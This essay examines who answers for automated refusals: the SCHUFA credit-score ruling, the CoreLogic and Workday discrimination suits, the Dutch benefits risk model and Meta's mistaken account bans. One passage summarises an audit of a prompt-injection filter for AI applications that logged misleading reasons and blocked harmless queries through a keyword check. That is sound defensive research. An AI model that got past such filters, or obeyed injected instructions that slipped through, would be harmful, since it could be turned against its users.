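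It works less well if the person does reach a human but has fewer options left by then. Suppose software withholds a lender's lowest rate from anyone with a default risk of 10% or more, and an underwriter then approves an applicant at a higher rate. The underwriter decided whether to lend, but the software had already ruled out the cheaper loan. The Wiesbaden court observed that a score normally determines "whether and how" a lender will contract with someone, which could include the price. The Court of Justice didn't mention prices in its answer, so an applicant would have to argue that the higher rate was itself a significant effect. The philosopher and lawyer Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, gives a similar example, in which software estimates what customers are willing to pay and people then use the estimate in decisions about insurance, housing or jobs.

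The remaining complication, which Hildebrandt considers perhaps the most important, is that a law focused on the final decision can miss the earlier ones that shaped it. The SCHUFA judgment moves the focus back one step, from the bank to the credit bureau. But someone also decided what data the bureau would receive. If a phone company wrongly reports an unpaid bill, that report may do more to cause the refusal than any choice by the bureau or the bank. The report isn't a probability, so the judgment doesn't obviously make it a decision, though the GDPR still requires the data to be accurate.

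A missing score can have the same effect as a bad one. According to Huertas, SCHUFA's new model produces no score for people with an unresolved payment problem. A lender that refuses everyone without a score is applying a knock-out rule. A judgment about producing "a probability value" doesn't directly cover a bureau that declines to produce one.

### Should a supplier's duties depend on its customers?

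Under the SCHUFA test, whether a credit score counts as an automated decision can depend on how the bank uses it. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below 90%, while another treats the score as one factor among several. If both receive the same score of 85.96% for an applicant, the credit bureau would be making an automated decision in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

Nathan Genicot argues in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that this rule is hard to apply. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, so the bureau would have to know in advance how its customers will use each score. This is even harder when landlords, employers and insurers also buy scores.

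Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision as a possible solution. He points to the United States, where bureaus must disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores. His approach would give suppliers certainty and let people correct errors before they apply. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 22, which requires a significant effect, and the Federal Court of Justice has now refused to require an explanation for scores that never influenced anyone's decision.

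A supplier can also do more than the objection assumes. It knows that lenders buy scores to decide whom to accept, and it can ask customers about their thresholds or require them by contract to disclose these. Once a bureau learns that a bank refuses everyone who scores below 90%, it can no longer plausibly describe its score as one factor among many. But smaller buyers might resist such questions, and a contract clause forbidding strong reliance on the score wouldn't help much if the buyer ignored it.

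The bureau could also avoid much of the uncertainty by explaining its scores to everyone, as SCHUFA has begun to do. Which customers rely on the scores would then matter less for the duty to explain, but it would still matter for the prohibition. Section 37a may now provide the necessary permission in Germany. In a country without such a law, a bureau would need people's consent or would have to know that its customers don't draw strongly on its scores.

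## Who answers for a scored refusal in United States law?

The United States has no general federal rule like Article 22. Two federal notice rules require the company that refuses someone to explain the refusal. People who also want to hold the score supplier responsible have mostly sued under discrimination law. In one such suit, a federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 for CoreLogic, which screened tenants for landlords. Another, against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, is still going.

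### The notice that says who decided

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit bureaus, tenant-screening companies and other businesses that sell reports about people. A lender or landlord that refuses someone because of such a report must tell them and name the company that supplied it. The notice must also say that the company didn't make the decision and can't explain it, and that the person can get a copy of the report and dispute errors. According to the CFPB, if a credit score contributed to a loan refusal, the lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit checks.

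Landlords tell refused applicants that the screening company didn't make the decision, whether they read the whole report and think it over or refuse everyone the company flags. SCHUFA likewise argued that its customers made the decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice looked at what lenders did with the score.

The notice helps an applicant most when the report contains a mistake, because the supplier can correct it. It helps much less when the report is accurate and the applicant objects to the rule the landlord applied.

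### Reasons from the stage the applicant failed

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, or that they can ask for them. A lender can't meet this requirement by saying that it used a credit report, or by listing the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. If overdue debts led to the refusal, the lender has to say so.

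The reasons must come from the component of the process "that the applicant failed", in the words of the official commentary.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score led to the refusal | Factors the system scored |
| The applicant passed the score, then an underwriter refused | What the underwriter reviewed, even if the score used the same facts |
| The score fell in the gray band, then an underwriter refused | Both the score and the underwriter's assessment |
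| An automatic-denial rule applied | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

In the earlier lending example, an applicant with a 12% risk could therefore get different explanations from two lenders. One with a single 10% threshold would take its reasons from the score alone, while one with a review band from 10% to 30% would also have to include what the underwriter found.

The lender also has some choice about which scored factors to name. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and also a comparison with all applicants. In each case, the lender looks for the factors on which the refused person fell furthest below the average. Suppose a lender requires 150 points and scores three factors:

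| Factor | Refused applicant | Average at or just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Share of credit limit used | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Age of oldest account | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 155 | 180 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects credit use (a gap of 20 points) and time in the job (15 points). The second selects time in the job (30 points) and the age of the oldest account (20 points). The applicant could infer only from the first notice that paying down a credit card might help.

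Neither method would produce the cut-off itself as a reason. If the lender in the earlier example lowered its threshold from 15% to 10%, the notices to the 200 people newly refused would list facts about them, such as a short time in a job, but not the lender's change of policy. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

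### What changed in 2026

The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, ended claims based on disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes designed for particular groups, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The amendments did not change the notice rules, and the component rule is still in the commentary.

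The first of these changes does affect what a refused borrower can do with the reasons. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one group, such as Black applicants, more than others without sufficient justification. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest involved such an allegation over the use of the default rate at an applicant's school. Under the amended regulation, a borrower whose notice named such a factor would have no disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

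These claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq, so a mortgage applicant may have a federal claim that a car loan applicant lacks. The new rule may not last, because a lawsuit in Washington, DC, asks a federal court to strike it down, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

### The refusal of Mikhail Arroyo

The CoreLogic case was also based on disparate impact. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or look after himself. His mother, Carmen Arroyo, rented a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut, and in April 2016 asked to move to a two-bedroom in the same building so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE, according to the Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

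CrimSAFE searches criminal records and filters them by criteria the landlord sets. For each type of offence, the landlord chooses how far back the software looks, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. By default, every user can see the full records. WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff because its executives worried that interests such as leasing commissions would influence staff decisions.

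The leasing agent who handled the application therefore saw only "Record(s) Found" and instructions to check whether the records applied to the applicant and to follow the landlord's policies. She couldn't check because she had no access to the records. She told Carmen Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note, according to the National Housing Law Project's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), filed for the Arroyos and a local fair housing group.

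The record was a 2014 shoplifting charge that never led to a conviction. Carmen Arroyo learned this from WinnResidential in December 2016. She contacted the Pennsylvania court, which withdrew the charge, and filed a complaint against WinnResidential with a state agency. Her son moved in only after WinnResidential relented in June 2017, 14 months after the refusal. In the meantime, a regional manager had passed the case up to vice-presidents, but nobody at WinnResidential opened the full record to reconsider the application.

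WinnResidential told the state agency that it didn't know the facts behind the finding and trusted CoreLogic's reports. It had produced the standard notice, stating that CoreLogic hadn't made the decision, but the Arroyos never received it. WinnResidential settled the complaint with a payment and fair housing training for its staff.

Carmen Arroyo also had trouble getting her son's file from CoreLogic. The company first asked for a power of attorney, which her son was no longer capable of granting. It later agreed to accept the court certificate putting her in charge of his affairs, but her copies lacked the required seal. The trial judge ordered CoreLogic to pay $1,000 plus punitive damages for the months when it had insisted on the power of attorney. The appeals court reversed that ruling because she hadn't sent a valid copy of the certificate, even after the company told her what it needed.

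### Why CoreLogic won

The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. Carmen Arroyo argued that CrimSAFE's reports shut out a disproportionate number of Hispanic applicants, and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center made the same argument for Black applicants. The appeals court dismissed the centre's claim because an organisation can't gain the right to sue simply by spending money to oppose a practice.

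The trial judge had decided in 2023 that the Act didn't apply to CoreLogic. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the Act doesn't exempt any type of company and a business can break it without being a landlord. But a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was the "proximate cause" of the harm, which means that its conduct was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold it responsible.

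Under a 2017 Supreme Court ruling, a company is liable only if its conduct has a direct relation to the harm, even if it could have foreseen that harm. Liability generally stops at the first step after the conduct. Without this limit, a company could be liable for effects that spread far through the housing market.

The appeals court treated CoreLogic's conduct as supplying the platform. WinnResidential then decided which offences and years counted, who could read the records, what message the staff saw, and whether to refuse the applicant. Because these decisions came between the platform and the refusal, the refusal was not a direct result of CoreLogic's conduct, and CoreLogic was not its legal cause.

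The causation analysis depends heavily on where the causal chain starts. WinnResidential had chosen its settings before Mikhail Arroyo applied. If the relevant conduct was CoreLogic's report on him, as the plaintiffs argued, only one decision came between the report and the refusal, and the person who made it had no other information to rely on. The court could still have found that this decision broke the chain, but the chain would have been much shorter than the one the court described.

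### The cat's paw argument

The plaintiffs also relied on the "cat's paw" doctrine, named after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, two supervisors who resented an employee's military service complained about him to a hospital executive, who reviewed his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the supervisors' bias could be a legal cause of the dismissal even though the executive made the decision.

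By that logic, the plaintiffs argued, a landlord's review wouldn't necessarily clear CoreLogic, and in this case the landlord hadn't done one. The Second Circuit replied that the doctrine covers a decision-maker who acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else's discrimination. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that WinnResidential asked for, and any discriminatory policy was WinnResidential's own.

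This distinction is reasonable because the supervisors in *Staub* introduced the bias, whereas CoreLogic applied a filter that its customer had chosen. But it only explains where the policy came from. It doesn't show that anyone exercised judgment about Mikhail Arroyo, and the facts suggest that nobody did.

### The case for holding CoreLogic responsible

The plaintiffs' case was strongest on the details of the product. CoreLogic also sold a plainer report that only listed an applicant's records. Landlords paid more for CrimSAFE, which CoreLogic advertised as a way to "free" their staff from interpreting criminal records. In August 2015, eight months before the refusal, CoreLogic promised in a proposal to WinnResidential that staff would receive an "accept/decline leasing decision".

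CoreLogic changed the message on the screen from "Decline" to "Record(s) Found", but the software still applied the landlord's filter in the same way. At the trial, a witness called the new wording "a soft way of saying 'you're declined'", according to the National Housing Law Project.

CoreLogic also set the options landlords could choose from. It created the categories of offence and sorted each record into one, and landlords couldn't change the categories or the sorting. One category combined vandalism with some traffic accidents, so a landlord couldn't screen out vandals without also screening out people who had been in those accidents. When a record had several dates, CoreLogic's system determined which one was used to calculate the record's age, which could affect whether a charge fell within the landlord's limit on how old a record could be.

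The plaintiffs compared CoreLogic to a property manager who turns away Black tenants on an owner's orders. Courts have held such managers liable for their own part since the early 1970s. The comparison is weaker for a filter that is neutral on its face, because a manager who follows an openly racist order knows that it discriminates. A screening company may not know how a filter affects each group until someone measures it, although CoreLogic was well placed to do that.

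The federal government supported the plaintiffs on the main legal point. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, compares tenant screening to home insurance. Lenders require insurance before they approve a mortgage, so courts have held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing cover: "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". The law still applies to the insurer even though lenders could waive the requirement. Similarly, many tenants now need a clean screening report to rent a home.

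The analogy isn't exact, because an insurer applies its own standards when it refuses people, while CoreLogic applied WinnResidential's. The appeals court cited the same insurance cases to show that companies other than landlords can be sued. It didn't explain how those cases fit its first-step rule, even though a lender's decision comes between the insurer's refusal and the loss of the house.

The government accepted that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, but argued that it shouldn't decide the case on its own. It wanted the trial court to look at how often landlords departed from CrimSAFE's results and how CoreLogic marketed the product. If a landlord refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a record, the government would count that as strong evidence that the report decided the outcome, but under the appeals court's approach all 98 refusals could still be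 the landlord's own decisions.

The plaintiffs presented statistics on CrimSAFE's effect on Black and Latino renters across Connecticut. Neither court assessed this evidence, because both courts decided the case on the question of cause first.

### Workday and the employer's agent

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday relies on a different legal theory. He sued in 2023, alleging that the company's screening tools discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because Mobley hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she allowed him to revise it. According to the law firm Proskauer, Mobley then argued that Workday was the agent of the employers that used its software.

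In July 2024 Lin let that argument proceed. Federal employment law can treat an agent as an employer if the employer has given it work that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. Workday could be directly liable if its customers had delegated that work to it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact.

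Her reasoning shows how the case could differ from CoreLogic's. According to Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin didn't find that the software worked this way.

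CoreLogic's contracts required landlords to acknowledge that CoreLogic wasn't their agent. The plaintiffs argued that such a clause couldn't settle whether it was one, but they didn't need to prove agency, because the Fair Housing Act can apply to anyone who makes housing unavailable. In the Workday case, the software company falls under the federal employment laws as an agent.

### From one applicant to 15,000

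On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw Workday's use of AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a possible common policy. The standard at this stage is lenient, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and a court looks more closely after the two sides exchange evidence.

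Political support for such claims had fallen by then. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had backed Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in their enforcement. The order didn't end private suits like Mobley's.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

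Between those rulings, on 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. She held that California law makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if the employers using its software were liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An applicant might therefore win against the software company without first proving a case against an employer.

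The June ruling could also help applicants outside California. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, controls and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that the state's law can cover conduct there wherever the rejected applicant lives. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools screened her out based on signs of medical leave and recovery from illness, which HR Dive links to her asthma and a past cancer. Lin threw out another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without asking permission.

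By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to reject those class actions and to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### What Workday says happened

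Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. The challenged features compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, or find past applicants for recruiters. Each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and its own staff decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide, job by job, whether it acted as the employer's agent.

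If Lin agrees, applicants could still sue individually, but each would need to show what the software did with their application and what the recruiter did next. Few rejected applicants would have that information at the start or the money to obtain it.

Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. In the plaintiffs' statements, 112 employers had switched on at least one challenged feature and nearly 500 hadn't. This could be a serious problem for the group, because members have to show that the tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

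Workday's next argument is weaker. It says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. But people who join a suit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere they describe. Suppose employers without the features interview 6% of older applicants and those with them interview 3%. The features would be associated with half the interview rate, yet rejected applicants would report the same experience from both. A useful test would compare interview rates by age, with and without the features, for applicants to similar jobs. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data from the other side didn't include it.

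The rulings so far only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove that Workday's tools discriminate and that Workday was an employer's agent; no court has decided either question.

### SafeRent's recommendation

In a third case, tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, another tenant-screening company, alleging that its scores put Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers at a disadvantage. They argued that the scores didn't account for the vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay more than $2 million and to stop showing landlords a recommendation to accept or decline applicants with vouchers.

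A landlord could still refuse those applicants, but would have to judge their files itself. The change went further than CoreLogic's switch from "Decline" to "Record(s) Found", because the new wording still showed staff that an applicant had failed the landlord's test. Because SafeRent settled, the case doesn't establish whether a supplier that makes such a recommendation is legally responsible for the refusal.

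### What separates the outcomes

The CoreLogic and Workday cases differ in several ways at once, so neither predicts the other's result.

| | CoreLogic | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | The landlord, from CoreLogic's options | Disputed |
| What followed the software's output | A leasing agent refused without seeing the record | Disputed: recruiters decided, or the software rejected people |
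| What the plaintiffs must prove | That CoreLogic directly caused the refusal | That employers delegated screening to Workday |
| Stage | Decided after a trial and an appeal | Before trial |

Both courts gave weight to who set the criteria. A landlord that tells CrimSAFE to flag any theft charge from the past seven years has written the rule itself. If the landlord instead buys a score from a supplier's own model and keeps the default cut-off, the supplier has chosen both the criteria and the threshold. That is much closer to what Mobley alleges, and a tenant refused this way would have a better argument than the Arroyos had, though the Second Circuit didn't have to decide such a case.

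The human step protected CoreLogic even though it added little. WinnResidential had the formal power to refuse and could have opened the record at any time during those 14 months. The court considered it enough that the landlord could choose. Under the European test, which depends on how strongly the recipient relies on a score, the court would have focused on the leasing agent's reliance on nothing else.

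CrimSAFE could also send refusal letters automatically. If it did, nobody at the landlord would look at the individual case before the letter went out, so the refusal would be harder to describe as the landlord's later decision. But the supplier would still have a defence, because the landlord would have chosen the filter and switched on the letters.

The stage of a case can matter as much as its facts. In 2020, the trial judge in the CoreLogic case found that the evidence could support a finding that the company had caused the refusal, partly because CrimSAFE's broad categories reduced landlords' discretion. In 2023, after a ten-day trial, the same judge ruled that the connection was too "tenuous". The product had not changed, but in 2020 the plaintiffs only had to show that they might be able to prove their case. The plaintiffs suing Workday are still at that earlier stage on whether the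 company acted as an agent of employers.

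## How does accountability drift away from whoever causes the refusal?

The law may settle which company is responsible for a refusal, but most people who are refused never go to court. They ask whoever they deal with directly, who may not have caused the refusal and may be unable to undo it. Accountability drift is the growing separation between whoever determines refusals and whoever has to explain, correct or pay for them. It can develop in several ways, some of which involve no bad faith.

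### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits those barriers for systems that learn from data, and argues that earlier failures to deal with them have left societies just as vulnerable, with more at stake.

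Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended the discussion in 2023 to "algorithmic supply chains", in which several organisations each provide part of a system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations these chains connect. Without that documentation, it is hard even to list everyone who contributed to a refusal.

Many people within one government contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their childcare costs, up to 96% on a low income. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and calculate the final amount later, so a family may have to repay some of it. From 2011 the government adopted increasingly harsh measures against fraud, and the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*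 (2021). The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. Some parents lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service held the cabinet responsible for designing bad laws, parliament for passing them, government agencies for acting unlawfully, and the administrative courts for ignoring devastating results they knew about. Budget cuts also contributed, because agencies had to justify their work with the money they recovered, which rewarded them for finding fraud even where there was none.

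Amnesty cites an article by the journalist Jesse Frederik whose title translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". The committee instead held all three branches of government responsible. But a parent with a debt of €30,000 needs to know which office can cancel it, and that finding doesn't identify one.

### When a flag becomes a finding

The tax authorities also ran a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims their staff should check. The model scored each new or changed claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, it was trained on past claims and used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The data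 protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Staff decided every selected claim by hand, so the model formally refused nobody. But they couldn't see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax authorities confirmed that they didn't know why a claim had been selected. If the model flagged a claim because the childcare centre was far away, a reviewer who knew this might have settled the matter with one phone call. Without the reason, reviewers had to look for anything wrong, and a small mistake could seem to confirm the suspicion. Amnesty reports that reviewers could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor.

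*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study, found that reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the nearly 93,000 claims the model selected. That alone doesn't show that reviewers deferred to the model, because it was meant to pick claims with errors, and they left the benefit unchanged or raised it in the other 30–40%.

The study compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons, and found no sign that reviewers handled the model's cases more harshly. Reviewers phoned the family or someone else involved, such as the childcare centre, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. But the study could not show whether a flag from the model made staff more likely to cut a benefit, because the researchers had chosen fixed numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from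 each source. One of the two comparison groups was also unsuitable because many of its cases had never had a manual review.

Reviewers did more often give the model's cases one lasting mark, which sent every later change in a family's claim to manual review. In the childcare files, they added it to 233 of 600 cases from the model and 186 of 600 others, and their guidelines didn't say clearly when to use it. The mark rarely led to new demands for evidence, but a family that the model had flagged once could face further checks whatever score its next claim received.

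According to Amnesty, a fixed rule gave parents labelled as fraudsters a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without any verification if they had to repay more than €3,000. They then lost the option of repaying in instalments. About 12% of the childcare claims that the model had selected led to this second label, but less than 1% of the rent claims did. The official study suggests that the rule may explain the gap. If so, the amount a family owed replaced evidence of what the parents had intended.

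Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021) provides the clearest evidence of officials treating suspicion as fact. It describes a separate fraud list that held reports on at least 244,273 people, including the results of fraud-detection algorithms. Staff sometimes marked a person as a "fraudster" without a proper investigation. When an investigation did clear someone, staff often failed to record it, so the suspicion stayed on the list for the next official to read.

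The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, admitted in a letter to people on the list that some had suffered unjustly because it had used entries wrongly, for instance to refuse to take part in a debt settlement. Most people on the list had never known they were on it. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) reports that Dutch citizens still often don't know that the government profiles them or how it arrives at a risk score.

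Few families contested the decisions that followed a flag from the risk model. The nearly 93,000 selected claims led to 3,700 formal objections, about 4%. In the childcare files that the official study sampled, 46 of 67 objections or requests for revision succeeded. Some families may have accepted a correct decision, but others couldn't write a useful objection because the tax authorities wouldn't tell them what was wrong.

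### The nearest person takes the blame

People can also blame an employee who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here the employee takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters,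 and the designers had given the operators misleading information.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could see and do.

The comparison with refusals has limits, because a wrongly refused customer rarely makes the news. A fraud analyst is more likely to be blamed for releasing a fraudulent payment than for refusing a legitimate one. The managers at the Israeli cheese factory similarly held an operator fully responsible for following an alert that was almost always right.

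Blame can also move the other way, from the person to the score. Like the judges in Kentucky, a fraud analyst who follows a recommendation may have some protection. If the analyst releases a fraudulent payment, the loss appears under the analyst's name. If the analyst confirms a block on an honest payment, probably no one will discover the mistake, and if someone does, the analyst can point to the score. Refusing is therefore safer for the analyst, even when the company would rather accept the risk.

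### Each company refers the complaint to the other

A person who is refused because of a purchased score may find that nobody admits making the decision. The deployer names the supplier, and the supplier says it only provided information, as Carmen Arroyo found when the leasing agent gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

When a lender and the company that supplies its credit scores each say they can't fully explain a refusal, both may be telling the truth. Suppose an applicant has a score of 610 and the lender requires 620. The supplier can explain the 610 but may not know the cut-off, and the lender doesn't know how the supplier calculated the score. If the applicant asks whether paying off a credit card would be enough to get the loan, neither can answer alone. The supplier might estimate that paying it off would add 15 points, but the applicant would also need to know that the loan requires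 10 more.

A lender is right to refer a complaint to the supplier when the supplier's record is wrong. But if the applicant objects to the cut-off, the supplier can only send them back to the lender.

### The missing record

A good record can show who caused a refusal, but organisations don't always keep one. The Dutch tax authorities didn't log who viewed, changed or exported entries in their fraud list, which makes it hard to trace how a false suspicion spread.

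Even the threshold for the Dutch risk model is uncertain. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to staff each month. It also reports the benefits office's statement that staff in principle checked every claim above 0.8, plus the next highest. The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims over 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so 100 can't have been the limit throughout. The tax authorities may have changed the rule, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

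A detailed log can also be misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a security filter they had built. The filter checks text for malicious instructions before it reaches an AI application, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. They ran the filter on 5,000 texts and compared its decisions with its records.

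The filter acted on a score that combined several signals, but it didn't log that score. It logged some of the signals, including a risk score based on how closely a text resembled known examples. In 1,552 cases, the log gave a score below the review threshold as the reason for the decision. In 1,030 of these, about two-thirds, the logged risk score was at or above the threshold of 0.36, so anyone who relied on the log would conclude that the filter had broken its own rule.

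The filter also used different thresholds during a warm-up period, which by default covers about 50 requests, and it didn't record which thresholds were in force. All 24 texts that it blocked for a high score were among the first 48 in the test. Twelve of them appeared again later, word for word, and the filter sent them to a person instead, although nobody had changed the settings.

The other 27 blocks came from a check meant for the application's replies, not from the score. The check was also scanning the first 100 characters of incoming text, mostly for words such as "password". It blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. For all 27 blocks, the log recorded the reason as a score below the review threshold, the same reason it recorded for the 1,525 texts that the filter allowed.

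An employee who used this log to answer a complaint would unknowingly give the wrong reason. The person who had asked about a password would be told that a score caused the refusal, and the company might adjust its thresholds without fixing the word check. Looking up the settings wouldn't have helped much, because the code contained four possible review thresholds. The filter's installation files set the review threshold at 0.42, but patterns in the recorded scores suggested it was 0.36.

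This was a research system, so the audit can't show how often banks or platforms have similar gaps. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş couldn't tell from the records which blocking threshold applied after the warm-up, even though they had full access to the code and every decision record, far more information than a refused customer would have.

### A wrongly closed account

Accountability can also drift within a single company. On 4 June 2025, Meta banned a man named David from Instagram, one of many users it accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. It rejected his appeal, according to Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations*. David said Meta had answered his questions with templates and AI-generated replies.

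On 3 July, the BBC asked Meta about David's ban. Within hours, Meta restored his account and apologised for getting it wrong, according to the BBC's *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (2025), but David still had no idea what had caused the ban.

David's appeals had achieved nothing in a month, but Meta then reversed the ban quickly. Somebody there therefore had the authority to restore the account and could see, or was willing to accept, that the ban was a mistake. Either David's appeals never reached such a person, or they arrived in a form that gave that person no reason to look closely.

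Human review doesn't guarantee a different result. According to Slashdot, the BBC understood that a moderator double-checked one user's case in June and decided that he had broken the rules. Many users couldn't get a human review at all. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that speaking to a human reviewer often required Meta Verified, a paid subscription.

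More than 500 people contacted the BBC to say they had lost accounts, and more than 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. These numbers don't give an error rate, because people who deserved a ban can also complain. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook groups but denied a wider one.

At this scale of enforcement, even a low error rate would affect many people. The Annapurna Express reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in July 2025 over sexualised content involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly accused 6,350 account holders. Meta also reported that mistakes fell in the first half of that year. This could still be true, because the average over all removals can improve while rarer, more serious mistakes continue.

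Similar cases continued into 2026. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, according to The Next Web (2026). Hackers had taken over the accounts, so Meta's software may have correctly identified the material but attributed it to the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

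An independent body reported that Meta had failed to respond to 98% of EU users' appeals against bans, according to the BBC's *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals*. Those users' formal right to appeal therefore had little practical value, while a few people with a journalist's help got an answer the same day. Meta's failure to respond doesn't prove that the bans were wrong.

### When is it really drift?

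Showing that accountability has drifted requires evidence that the party answering for a refusal could not have changed it, while a party that could have changed it doesn't have to answer. Dividing up the work isn't enough. A bank that buys a score from another company can still answer for its refusals if it chooses its own cut-off and corrects its mistakes when customers complain, even if nobody at the bank could rebuild the model. A receptionist who passes on bad news isn't a case of drift either, as long as the customer can reach the person who decided.

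Meeting that test takes more than the authority to act. The operators at Three Mile Island were free to leave the pumps running, but the information they had gave them reason not to. A reviewer with full power to override a score is in a similar position if the file leaves out the fact that would justify an override.

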